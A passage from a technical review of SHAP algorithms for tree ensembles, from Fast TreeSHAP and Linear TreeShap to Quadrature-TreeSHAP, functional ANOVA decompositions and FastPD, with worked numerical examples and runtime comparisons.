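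Amoukou and colleagues also found a problem with categorical features. Programs often encode a feature such as region as several columns, one for each region, and users add up the columns' SHAP values to get a value for region. The sum is generally wrong, because splitting one player into several changes the game for all the players. In one of the team's examples, the sum had the wrong sign. The correct method treats the columns as a single player, so they are either all known or all hidden.

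Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, corrected the path-dependent procedure more directly. At each split on a hidden feature, a small model uses the known features to predict which branch a row would take. In the running example, this model would learn that 80 per cent of rows with B = 1 go to the branch A = 1, and the procedure would return the correct 80. Training a model for every split and every coalition would take too long in a large ensemble, so Zhou and colleagues fit one shallow tree, with a simple regression model in each leaf, to the ensemble's predictions and use only the few features most closely related to each split. In their simulations, the method was more accurate than several existing ones, but its values explain the shallow tree, so they describe the ensemble only as well as the tree approximates it.

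### Leaving out the branches not taken

Even correct SHAP values can credit a feature that the model did not use for a prediction. Amoukou and colleagues describe a model that uses $X_1$ and $X_2$ when $X_5$ is negative, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ when it is positive. For a row with a negative $X_5$, the features $X_3$ and $X_4$ can still receive credit, because some coalitions leave out $X_5$, and the average for those coalitions includes the part of the model that uses $X_3$ and $X_4$.

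Campbell and colleagues regard this as a fault when the aim is to explain how a model reached a particular prediction. They propose that a feature should receive zero if the row's own path never tests it, and define a new game, Eject, that meets this requirement. Eject follows the row down the tree until it reaches a split on a hidden feature, then stops and returns the average output at that node.

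For the row (1,1), if only A is known, the procedure stops at the node that splits on B and returns that node's average, 80. If only B is known, it stops at the root and returns 40, as it does when neither feature is known. The SHAP values are therefore 50 for A and 10 for B. For the row (0,1), they are −40 for A and 0 for B, whereas both versions of TreeSHAP give −45 for A and 5 for B.

Eject and path-dependent TreeSHAP can give quite different explanations on real data. Campbell and colleagues trained a forest of 10,000 trees on the activity of 12,770 genes in 295 breast cancer patients, to predict survival without a return of the disease. For some patients, path-dependent TreeSHAP gave values as large as the average gene's to genes that no tree had tested on the patient's path. In a model of ten-year mortality, the TreeSHAP values showed clear trends for pulse pressure and white blood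 cells that were hard to see in the Eject values. The team suggested that because TreeSHAP also uses branches the input does not follow, its values are better at showing general patterns in the data but worse at describing a single prediction.

But the features on a row's path depend on the layout of the tree. For the row (0,0), the tree that splits on A first never tests B, so Eject gives A −40 and B 0. The tree that splits on B first never tests A, so Eject gives A 0 and B −40. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives each feature −20 in both trees. Filom and colleagues also found that Eject can give different values for trees that compute the same function.

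## 2021–2026: faster and numerically stable algorithms

Despite the dispute over its meaning, the path-dependent game remains the most widely used for tree ensembles, which Wettenstein and colleagues attribute to how little computation it requires. TreeSHAP needs $O(TLD^2)$ steps per row. In *Fast TreeSHAP*, Jilei Yang of LinkedIn estimates that TreeSHAP takes 15 hours on a server with 100 processor cores to explain 20 million rows for a random forest of 400 trees of depth 12. Later algorithms reduced this time, and testing them revealed that rounding errors can ruin the results for deep trees.

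### Stored tables and parallel paths

If a row fails a feature's condition on the path to a leaf, any coalition containing that feature has no weight there. TreeSHAP still reserves space for such features in its list of coalition sizes. Fast TreeSHAP v1 leaves them out and multiplies their hidden factors separately. If a row meets half of the conditions on an average path, the list is half as long and the algorithm calls UNWIND about half as often, so this part of the work should fall to a quarter. In Yang's tests, the whole program ran only 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP, probably because its other tasks take as long as before.

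Fast TreeSHAP v2 uses the fact that many rows meet the same conditions on a path. A path with $d$ features has at most $2^d$ combinations of met and failed conditions, so the algorithm computes the sum over coalitions for each combination in advance and looks it up later. For the leaf with output 100 in the running example, it needs three numbers:

| Conditions met by the row, apart from the one on the feature being credited | Stored sum |
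|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 0.75 |
| B = 1 | 0.9 |

To credit A in the row (1,1), the algorithm looks up 0.9 and calculates 100 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 45. The row (1,0) fails the condition on B, so the algorithm looks up 0.5 instead and multiplies by B's hidden factor of 0.8, which gives 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20. The algorithm uses the same three numbers for all four kinds of row.

Explaining $K$ rows this way takes $O(TL\,2^D D+KTLD)$ steps. The preparation reduces the total time once $K$ exceeds roughly $2^{D+1}/D$, which is about 21 rows at depth 6 and 2,341 at depth 14. Memory is the tighter limit, because each tree needs up to $L\,2^D$ stored numbers. For a full tree, that is 8 MB at depth 10 and 2 GB at depth 14, and each further level quadruples it. But deep trees are rarely full. At depth 16 a full tree would need 32 GB, while the largest table in Yang's tests took 1.76 GB.

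Those tests used random forests of 100 trees on four datasets, with 10,000 rows to explain. Version 2 was up to three times as fast as TreeSHAP at depth 12 but only about twice as fast at depth 16, where preparation took between 26 and 38 per cent of its running time. Anyone who explains new rows with the same model can reuse the tables, which makes version 2 between 2.6 and 3.2 times as fast as TreeSHAP at depth 16. The work Woodelf does to prepare for the path-dependent game similarly grows exponentially with tree depth.

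GPUTreeShap, by Mitchell and colleagues, runs the original calculation in parallel on a graphics processor, treating each path from the root to a leaf as a separate task. Graphics processors run threads in groups of 32 that all carry out the same instruction, so the program first packs the paths into groups that leave few threads idle. Packing takes time, and the program cannot handle trees deeper than 32.

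Wettenstein and colleagues compared the speed of GPUTreeShap with that of TreeSHAP running on a CPU, using models for four datasets. GPUTreeShap explained 1,000 rows about 3.5 to 5 times as fast on the largest model for each dataset. It was slower on the smallest model for three of the datasets, but both programs took less than a hundredth of a second on those models.

### Each leaf as a polynomial

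In 2022, *Linear TreeShap* removed one factor of $D$ from the running time without an exponential table. It starts by writing a leaf's game in a different form. Let $c_\ell$ be the leaf's contribution when no feature is known, which is its output multiplied by all the hidden factors on its path. When feature $j$ becomes known, the contribution is multiplied by $q_j$, which is $1/h_j$ if the row meets the path's conditions on $j$ and 0 otherwise.

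In the running example, the leaf with output 100 has $c_\ell=100\times0.5\times0.8=40$. For the row (1,1), the multipliers are $1/0.5=2$ for A and $1/0.8=1.25$ for B. The four values of the game are 40, 40 × 2 = 80, 40 × 1.25 = 50 and 40 × 2 × 1.25 = 100, as before.

The algorithm turns these numbers into a polynomial with one factor per feature:

$$G(y)=c_\ell\prod_{j\in P}(q_j+y)=40\,(2+y)(1.25+y)=100+130y+40y^2.$$

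Its coefficients are the totals for coalitions of each size: 100 with both features known, 80 + 50 = 130 with one known, and 40 with none. To find A's SHAP value, we first divide by A's factor, $2+y$, which leaves $50+40y$. The coefficients are now the leaf's contributions with A hidden, 50 if B is known and 40 if it is not. Each has a Shapley weight of one half, so their weighted sum is 45, and multiplying by $q_A-1=1$ gives 45. For B, the division leaves $80+40y$, the weighted sum is 60, and multiplying by $q_B-1=0.25$ gives 15.

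TreeSHAP removes each feature separately at every leaf. Linear TreeShap saves time by adding the leaves' polynomials first. All the leaves below one branch of a split on feature A have the same factor for A, so the algorithm can divide the sum of their polynomials by that factor once. If the tree tests A again further down, the factor changes, and the algorithm subtracts the credit it calculated with the old factor.

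Paths with different numbers of features produce polynomials of different degrees, which have different Shapley weights. Multiplying the lower-degree polynomial by $1+y$ solves this by raising its degree. The extra factor represents a dummy feature with a multiplier of 1, which does not change the other features' Shapley values. For example, $(50+40y)(1+y)=50+90y+40y^2$. The weights for three features are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and the weighted sum is again 45.

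Linear TreeShap stores the polynomial's values at a fixed set of points instead of its coefficients, so multiplying two polynomials only requires multiplying their values point by point. This keeps the work at each node to $O(D)$ steps. One tree then takes $O(LD)$ steps, with the same $O(D^2+M)$ memory as TreeSHAP. In tests on two datasets with trees of depth 2 to 18, Linear TreeShap was faster than TreeSHAP and both versions of Fast TreeSHAP. At depth 18 on one dataset, Fast TreeSHAP v2 needed so much memory that it fell back to version 1.

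### Rounding errors in deep trees

The Shapley weights apply to coefficients, so Linear TreeShap has to convert its stored values back to coefficients. The conversion inverts a Vandermonde matrix, in which each row lists the powers $1, y, y^2, \dots$ of one point. With many points between −1 and 1, the columns for high powers become hard to tell apart. For instance, $y^{18}$ and $y^{20}$ are both almost zero except near −1 and 1. Very different coefficients can therefore produce nearly the same values, so a small rounding error in the values can become a large error in the coefficients.

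A matrix's condition number measures how much the matrix can magnify a relative error. For Vandermonde matrices with real points, it grows exponentially with the number of points. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that it exceeds 100,000 for trees of depth 20, enough to lose five of the roughly 16 digits in double-precision arithmetic.

To measure the effect, they trained decision trees of increasing depth on a dataset with 11 features, which gives only 2,048 coalitions, few enough to compute the correct Shapley values directly from the formula. Linear TreeShap's error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of TreeGrad-Shap, their own algorithm. This ratio compares the errors of the two algorithms, not the SHAP values themselves. If TreeGrad-Shap's error were $10^{-16}$, about the limit of double precision, Linear TreeShap's would be 0.1, which is serious for a model that predicts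 probabilities. Trees of depth 6 are much safer, because their matrices are small.

Better matrices reduce the error only up to a point. Linear TreeShap's published code uses a smaller matrix wherever the polynomial has a lower degree, which lowers the error but adds $O(D^3)$ steps of preparation. Li and colleagues also tried points evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane, which brings the condition number to 1, the minimum. But with many points, some intermediate numbers become too small for the computer to represent, and the error grew from about $10^{-8}$ with 35 points to 10 with 65.

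The original TreeSHAP loses accuracy through cancellation, although it has no Vandermonde matrix. When a computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the leading digits cancel and the rounding errors remain. For example, 1.234567 − 1.234561 = 0.000006, so two numbers with seven significant digits give a result with only one. UNWIND performs a chain of such subtractions, each depending on the previous result.

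In the UNWIND formula, an error in $u_s$ enters $u_{s-1}$ multiplied by $h(d-s)/s$. On a path with 48 features, removing a feature with hidden factor $h = 0.9$ multiplies the error by 13.5, 20.7 and 42.3 in the last three steps, a combined factor of almost 12,000.

Wettenstein and colleagues observed this instability in a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images with 784 pixel features. As they increased the maximum tree depth, they checked whether the SHAP values still added up to the prediction minus the average prediction. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32. The algorithm's formula is exact for the path-dependent game at any depth, but a computer with limited precision cannot always evaluate it accurately.

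### Banzhaf values as an alternative

In 2022, Adam Karczmarz and colleagues proposed replacing the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which is easier to compute accurately. Because Banzhaf values weight all coalitions equally, the algorithm doesn't need to track coalition sizes. Each of the other features on the path is known in half of the coalitions, so it contributes its average factor, $(1+q_j)/2$.

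In the running example, A's Banzhaf value for the row (1,1) is 40 × (2 − 1) × 1.125 = 45, and B's is 40 × (1.25 − 1) × 1.5 = 15. These equal the SHAP values because, with two features, both rules take the simple average of the same two contributions.

With three features, the rules generally give different values. The earlier example function outputs 100 when three independent features are all 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the row (1,1,1), the leaf contributes 12.5 when no feature is known, and every multiplier is 2. Each feature's Banzhaf value is 12.5 × 1.5² ≈ 28.1, compared with a SHAP value of about 29.2. The three Banzhaf values add up to 84.4, not the 87.5 that local accuracy requires.

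Wettenstein and colleagues cite work by Karczmarz's team as showing that Shapley and Banzhaf values often give similar explanations for trees, and that Banzhaf values are less affected by rounding errors. A user who needs the attributions to add up to the prediction would still want Shapley values. Karczmarz's team also published an $O(LD)$ algorithm for Shapley values, but according to Li and colleagues, one of its steps is as ill-conditioned as Linear TreeShap's matrix.

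### The Shapley value as an integral

TreeGrad-Shap combines the stability of Banzhaf values with the properties of Shapley values. It relies on a weighted Banzhaf value, in which each of the other features is known with a probability $p$ that need not be one half:

$$B_i(p)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{M-1-|S|}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose every feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $p$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $p$, so the expected contribution of $i$ is $B_i(p)$. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so averaging over $p$ gives the Shapley value:

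$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 B_i(p)\,dp.$$

We can also check this from the weights. The integral of $p^{s}(1-p)^{M-1-s}$ from 0 to 1 is $s!\,(M-s-1)!/M!$, which is the weight of a coalition of size $s$ in the Shapley formula.

For a leaf, $B_i(p)$ is a simple product. Each of the other features on the path has a factor of 1 if it is hidden and $q_j$ if it is known, and these events are independent, so we can average each factor separately:

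$$B_i^\ell(p)=c_\ell\,(q_i-1)\prod_{j\in P\setminus\{i\}}\bigl(1-p+p\,q_j\bigr).$$

In the running example, this gives

$$\phi_A=\int_0^1 40\,(1+0.25p)\,dp=\int_0^1(40+10p)\,dp=45,$$
$$\phi_B=\int_0^1 40\times0.25\,(1+p)\,dp=\int_0^1(10+10p)\,dp=15.$$

The integrand for A rises from 40, A's contribution when B is always hidden, to 50, A's contribution when B is always known.

On a path with $d$ features, the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes the integral of a polynomial as a weighted sum of its values at a few specially chosen points. With $n$ points, it is exact for polynomials of degree up to $2n-1$, so $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ points are enough.

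The running example needs a single point, $p=0.5$, where the integrand equals the Banzhaf value. The function of three features has the integrand $12.5(1+p)^2$ and needs two points, at about 0.211 and 0.789. The integrand equals 18.3 and 40.0 at these points, and the average is 29.2, the correct SHAP value.

TreeGrad-Shap makes one pass through the tree for each point. Each pass takes $O(L)$ steps and there are about $D/2$ points, so the total is $O(LD)$, the same as for Linear TreeShap. TreeGrad-Shap doesn't use the polynomial's coefficients, so it avoids both the Vandermonde matrix and UNWIND.

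### Eight points for any depth

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, the 2026 algorithm that also speeds up interaction values, uses the same calculation but always with eight points. This is exact for paths with up to 16 different features. For longer paths, the result is approximate, but the error is smaller than the rounding error in the output, which has about seven significant digits.

Wettenstein and colleagues checked this against TreeGrad-Shap on nine models. One was a Fashion-MNIST model with up to 48 different features on a path, for which TreeGrad-Shap used 26 points. The largest difference on any model was about $2\times10^{-11}$. In the test that made TreeSHAP unstable, six points gave acceptable accuracy, and using more than eight brought no visible improvement.

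With a fixed number of points, the running time for one row is $O(TL)$, without either factor of $D$. The fixed number also lets a CPU handle four points with a single instruction, and means a GPU no longer needs to sort paths by length.

The team compared the method with XGBoost's existing TreeSHAP on 12 models, three for each of four datasets. On an ordinary processor, it was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast, with a median of 3.84. These are some of the times for 1,000 rows:

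| Model | Maximum depth | TreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, 10 trees or so | 6 | 0.003 s | 0.003 s | 1.06 |
| California housing, 1,000 trees | 16 | 29.0 s | 7.7 s | 3.8 |
| Adult census data, 1,000 trees | 16 | 7.8 s | 1.3 s | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 trees | 16 | 51.8 s | 5.6 s | 9.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 trees | 52 | 8.3 s | 0.8 s | 10.6 |

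On a graphics processor, the new method was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeShap on 11 of 12 models. GPUTreeShap could not run on the other, the Fashion-MNIST model of depth 52, which the new method explained in 0.4 seconds.

XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version of the new algorithm into the library's code. According to the paper, it was due in the first release after 3.2.0, and the GPU version was still in development. Versions up to and including 3.2.0 use the older algorithm. Users do not need to change their programs. The SHAP package also benefits, because it calls XGBoost's own code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models.

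| Algorithm | Steps to explain $K$ rows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | $KTLD^2$ | Cancellation in deep trees |
| Fast TreeSHAP v1 | $KTLD^2$, with a smaller constant | Modest speedup |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | $TL\,2^D D+KTLD$ | Memory grows exponentially with depth |
| GPUTreeShap | $KTLD^2$, in parallel | Needs a graphics processor; depth at most 32 |
| Linear TreeShap | $KTLD$ | Large rounding errors in deep trees |
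| TreeGrad-Shap | $KTLD$ | More points for deeper trees |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | $KTL$ | Not formally exact above 16 features per path |

All of these algorithms compute the values of the path-dependent game, so their results still depend on the order of a tree's splits.

### Fitted trees as stand-ins for other models

Fast algorithms for trees can also help explain other kinds of models. A common approach is to train a tree ensemble to imitate another model's predictions and then explain the ensemble. However, the explanation describes the ensemble and is not corrected for any differences between it and the original model.

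Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit the trees to the game instead of the model and then correct the error. They evaluate $v(S)$ for a random sample of coalitions and train an XGBoost model $f$ to predict it. The inputs to $f$ are 1 for each known feature and 0 for each hidden one. Since the Shapley value is linear,

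$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f).$$

An exact tree algorithm computes the first term, and the second is estimated from the sampled coalitions. The sampling noise depends on how far $f$ is from $v$, so a close fit reduces it.

Suppose the fitted tree matches the path-dependent game from the running example, whose values are 40, 80, 50 and 100, except that it predicts 40 instead of 50 when only B is known. The tree's Shapley values are 50 for A and 10 for B. The error $v-f$ is 10 when only B is known and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley values are −5 for A and 5 for B. Adding the two sets of Shapley values gives the correct 45 for A and 15 for B. The correction is exact here because we know the error for every coalition, but it would be an estimate if we knew the error only for a sample of coalitions.

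Witter and colleagues divide the sample of coalitions into ten parts and train ten models, each on nine parts. They correct each model with the part left out of its training, because the trees are already fitted to the training coalitions and their errors there would look too small. The average of the ten results is unbiased, meaning it has no systematic error.

They tested the method on eight datasets, using neural networks for those with fewer than 30 features and random forests for the rest, so that they could compute the correct values. Each method could evaluate 40 coalitions per feature. On average, the tree method's squared error was 11 times lower than that of Permutation SHAP, which samples orders of the features, and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. It was also 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP and the most accurate earlier method.

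Testing on random forests may have favoured the method, since trees are well suited to imitating other trees, but this does not explain the whole advantage. In a separate test on Banzhaf values and other alternatives to the Shapley value, the method's average error was lower than that of the best earlier estimator by a factor of 390 on random forests and 243 on neural networks.

The method is less accurate than KernelSHAP when it has only a few coalitions per feature to train on, because the trees then fit the game poorly. Training ten models also takes time. A version that trains one model on the whole sample runs 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but its error is typically 1.8 times as large, so it makes sense mainly when evaluating the original model is fast.

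## 2023–2025: splitting the model into main effects and interactions

A SHAP value belongs to one row, so two people with the same blood pressure can receive different values for it. A functional decomposition describes the whole model instead. It writes the output as a constant, plus a function of each single feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

$$f(x)=g_\emptyset+\sum_i g_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+g_{1\dots M}(x).$$

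The one-feature functions are the main effects, and the others are interactions. Everyone with the same blood pressure has the same main effect for it, and everyone with the same age and blood pressure has the same interaction effect for that pair.

### Many ways to split one function

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that effects can move freely between main effects and interactions, so contradictory descriptions can represent the same model. The running example, which computes 100 × A × B, can be written as a single pair function, with no main effect for either feature. It can also be written with main effects of 50 for A = 1 and 50 for B = 1, plus a pair function that subtracts 50 whenever the two features differ. Both versions return the right output for every row.

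A further condition is therefore needed. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, chose one based on partial dependence functions. The partial dependence function of a set $S$ is the model's average output when we fix the features in $S$ and take the others from background data. This is the $v(S)$ of the interventional game. The condition is that the components inside $S$ add up to it:

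$$\sum_{U\subseteq S}g_U(x_U)=v(S)\quad\text{for every } S.$$

This determines the components one after another, starting with the smallest. The constant is the average output, $v(\emptyset)$. A main effect is $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$, and a pair effect is whatever remains of $v(\{i,j\})$ after we subtract the constant and the two main effects. For the running example, the result is:

| Row (A, B) | Constant | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Pair effect | Output |
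|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| (1,0) | 40 | 10 | −40 | −10 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 40 | −40 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 40 | −40 | −40 | 40 | 0 |

If we average over A in this table, weighting each of its values by one half, the main effect of A averages −15 and the pair effect averages +15, whatever the value of B. These averages cancel, so dropping the components that involve A from the model gives the same result as averaging the model's output over A.

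Hiabu and colleagues used this to remove a protected feature from a trained model. They simulated salaries that rose by 1 unit per weekly working hour, with an extra 20 units for men. Men worked 40 hours on average and women 30, so the gap of about 30 units consisted of 10 for hours and 20 for sex itself. Retraining XGBoost without sex left the median gap in its predictions at 29.8, because working hours acted as a proxy for sex. Dropping every component that contained sex reduced the gap to 10.6. This is the right answer only if sex influences hours and the difference due to hours is acceptable. The method also relies on the model's predictions for men who work hours typical of women and women who work hours typical of men, and such people may be rare in the data.

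### From components to SHAP values

The condition makes $v(S)$ a sum of components, so each component acts as a small game of its own. It pays $g_U(x_U)$ once all the features in $U$ are known, and nothing before that. These are the games from the proof that Shapley values are unique: the members of $U$ share the payment equally and all other features get nothing. By linearity,

$$\phi_i=g_i+\frac12\sum_j g_{ij}+\frac13\sum_{j<k}g_{ijk}+\dots+\frac1M\,g_{1\dots M}.$$

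*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) uses the Shapley formula to derive the weight of each effect in a model with three features. If feature 1 is added first, with weight 1/3, it contributes $g_1$. If it is added second, it contributes $g_1+g_{12}$ or $g_1+g_{13}$, with weight 1/6 each. If it is added last, with weight 1/3, it contributes $g_1+g_{12}+g_{13}+g_{123}$. The main effect $g_1$ appears in every case, so its total weight is 1. The interaction $g_{12}$ has weight 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and $g_{123}$ has weight 1/3 because it appears only when feature 1 is added last.

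For the row (1,1) of the running example, each feature receives 10 + 40/2 = 30, as before. For (1,0), A receives 10 − 5 = 5 and B receives −40 − 5 = −45. A's main effect is 10 in both rows, so its SHAP value changes only because of the pair effect.

### What SHAP values and partial dependence plots leave out

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* uses the function $x_1+2x_1x_2$ to show that neither SHAP values nor partial dependence plots describe a model completely. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.3. The components are then

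$$g_\emptyset=0.6,\quad g_1=x_1-0.6,\quad g_2=-0.6,\quad g_{12}=2x_1x_2+0.6.$$

A partial dependence plot of one feature shows the constant plus that feature's main effect. For $x_1$ this is a straight line with a slope of 1, but the actual slope is 3 when $x_2=1$ and −1 when $x_2=-1$. The plot for $x_2$ is flat at zero, although changing $x_2$ changes the output in every row where $x_1$ is not zero.

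The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1+x_1x_2-0.3$, which combines the main effect of $x_1$ with half of the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. For the row (1, −0.7), the main effect is 0.4 and half of the interaction is −0.4, so the SHAP value is 0. Someone who saw only this number would conclude that $x_1$ had no influence on the prediction. Hiabu and colleagues found the same cancellation in a similar function.

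### Shapley values and additive models

Statisticians have long built generalized additive models, which are sums of one-feature curves, because a reader can plot and inspect every curve. Later versions add functions of two or more features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) showed in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values implicitly turn any model into such a sum.

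The n-Shapley values are the k-SII scores from the comparison of interaction indices, and they assign a score to every group of up to $n$ features. They are ordinary Shapley values when $n=1$, SHAP interaction values when $n=2$, and the components of a full decomposition when $n=M$. In the earlier game, whose value is 100 only if all four features are known, each feature gets 25 at $n=1$ and −25 at $n=2$. At $n=4$, the group of all four features gets 100 and everything else gets 0.

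The full decomposition of the model depends on the choice of game. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that decompositions correspond one-to-one with games in which $v(S)$ depends only on the known features and equals the model's output when all are known. The interventional game gives the decomposition that Hiabu's team proposed, while the path-dependent and conditional games give different ones.

If a model has no interactions among more than $n$ features, its n-Shapley values in the interventional game are exactly its components, even when the features are correlated. In the conditional game, this is guaranteed only if the features are independent. Ordinary interventional SHAP values thus fully describe a model without interactions. To check this, Bordt and von Luxburg approximated the SHAP values of an additive model with KernelSHAP, and the values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

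For other models, ordinary SHAP values lose information. Different functions can have the same SHAP values, and a feature can score zero while taking part in several interactions with opposite signs.

### The rival condition: functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA, also called the Hoeffding decomposition, requires interactions to be pure. Once we know the values of some of the features in a group, but not all of them, the group's effect must average zero over the real data:

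$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_U(X_U)\mid X_I\bigr]=0\quad\text{for every smaller set } I\subset U.$$

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent features, and Charles Stone and Giles Hooker later extended it to dependent ones. In this decomposition, an interaction contains only the effects that no smaller group of features can account for.

In the running example, functional ANOVA gives A = 1 a main effect of 25 and A = 0 a main effect of −25, and the same for B. The pair effect is 10 when the features are equal and −40 when they differ. The output of 100 for (1,1) is therefore 40 + 25 + 25 + 10 instead of 40 + 10 + 10 + 40. In this symmetric case, the effects under the two conditions differ only by constants, with each main effect 15 higher and the pair effect 30 lower under functional ANOVA.

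With other data, the shapes of the curves differ too. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, gives the formulas for $x_1x_2$ when both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The partial dependence condition gives each feature a constant main effect of $-\rho$. Functional ANOVA gives each a U-shaped one,

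$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x^2-1),$$

because a large value of one feature, positive or negative, makes a large product likely when the two are positively correlated.

Functional ANOVA avoids two objections from the dispute over games. Unlike the conditional game, it assigns no effect to a feature that the model ignores, and unlike the interventional game, it averages over real combinations of features. But when features are correlated, splitting each component equally among its features does not generally give the interventional SHAP values. Herren and colleagues say in the 2026 revision of their paper that earlier versions had not made this clear. SHAP values are always an equal split of the components defined by the game, but those components are functional ANOVA effects only if the features are independent.

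It is also harder to compute. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes that simple formulas exist for independent features but not for dependent ones. Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, estimates the components of each tree by least squares, penalising any departure from the condition. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the number of rows but can grow exponentially with tree depth.

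For the same model of California house prices, TreeSHAP's path-dependent values attributed 16 per cent of the output variance to the interaction between longitude and latitude, while TreeHFD attributed 4 per cent. TreeHFD's main effect of longitude also had a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which was barely visible in TreeSHAP's.

In a simulation with six features, each pair having a correlation of 0.5, Bénard also found that TreeSHAP's path-dependent components were mostly closer to functional ANOVA than to the interventional or conditional decomposition. However, TreeSHAP's total error relative to functional ANOVA stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 as the data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14. Nobody has yet explained theoretically why TreeSHAP's components resemble those of functional ANOVA.

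### Tree depth limits the interactions

A decomposition of $M$ features has $2^M$ components, but in a tree ensemble most of them are zero. If the path to a leaf doesn't test feature $j$, knowing $j$ never changes that leaf's contribution to $v(S)$. Each component is a sum of values $v(S)$ with alternating signs, so for any group containing $j$, the leaf's terms with and without $j$ cancel, and the leaf adds nothing to the group's effect. The features in a group can therefore interact only if some path tests all of them.

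A path in a tree of depth $D$ tests at most $D$ features, so neither the tree nor a sum of such trees has interactions among more than $D$ features. As with pairs, this limit does not hold in the conditional game.

For boosted trees of depth two, the SHAP interaction matrix plus a constant gives the complete decomposition. XGBoost's default maximum depth of 6 allows interactions among up to six features. This limit applies to the model's raw output. Converting log-odds to probabilities can create interactions between features from different trees.

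We can also limit the number of nonzero components. In a full tree of depth 4, each split adds at most one component for each group that combines its own feature with any, or none, of the features tested above it. The root adds up to 1, the two splits below it up to 2 each, the next four up to 4 each and the last eight up to 8 each, for a maximum of 85. The 6,765 trees of the mortality model could therefore produce up to about 575,000 nonzero components, out of $2^{79}$ possible components for its 79 features.

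A single tree of depth 6 has at most 1,365 components. CatBoost, another boosting library, builds trees that use the same test at every node of a level. As *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* points out, such a tree cannot contain more features than its depth, so at depth 6 it has at most 63 components.

### FastPD

Computing the components requires $v(S)$ for many sets $S$, but most fast algorithms return only the SHAP values. The XGBoost algorithm that Hiabu's team published in 2022 weighted branches by cover, so it actually used the path-dependent game. In 2025, a team that again included Munir Hiabu and Marvin Wright introduced FastPD, which computes partial dependence functions exactly for the background data it receives.

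FastPD starts from a formula for one tree:

$$v(S)=\sum_\ell w_\ell\cdot\mathbf 1\bigl[x \text{ meets the path's conditions on } S\bigr]\cdot p_\ell(S).$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the output at leaf $\ell$, the second factor is 1 or 0, and $p_\ell(S)$ is the share of background rows that meet the path's conditions on all the other features. Only the second factor depends on the row being explained, so the algorithm can compute the shares in advance.

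In the preparation step, the background rows move down the tree in several lists. Each list is labeled with the set of features whose conditions it ignores. The root has one list with all the rows and an empty label. At a split on a new feature, the algorithm sends two versions of every list down each branch, one with only the rows that take that branch and one with all the list's rows and the feature added to its label. If the feature is already in a list's label, the list passes through unchanged.

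For the leaf with output 100 in the running example, the lists and the resulting values for the row (1,1) are:

| Conditions ignored | Background rows in the list | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, with A = 1 and B = 1 | 40 |
| On A | 50, with B = 1 | 50 |
| On B | 50, with A = 1 | 50 |
| On both | 100 | 100 |

In the evaluation step, the algorithm goes through the tree once for each set $S$. At a split on a feature in $S$, it follows the row's own branch, and at any other split it follows both. At each leaf it reaches, it multiplies the leaf's output by the share of rows in the list labelled with the path features in $S$. Sets that contain the same features from the tree have the same value, so the algorithm computes that value only once.

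If a tree uses $F$ different features, explaining $K$ rows against $R$ background rows takes at most on the order of

$$2^{D+F}(K+R)$$

steps. The sum $K+R$ replaces the product $KR$ of the direct method, but the exponential factor limits FastPD to fairly shallow trees. Memory is another constraint, although the algorithm can keep the length of each list instead of the rows once the preparation is finished.

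The team timed the methods on a model with 20 trees of depth 5 and seven features, using 8,000 rows both as background data and as rows to explain. Direct calculation took 3.8 hours and interventional TreeSHAP took 295 seconds. FastPD and PLTreeSHAP each took 1.26 seconds, but PLTreeSHAP computes only SHAP values. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09 seconds.

### FastPD against path-dependent values

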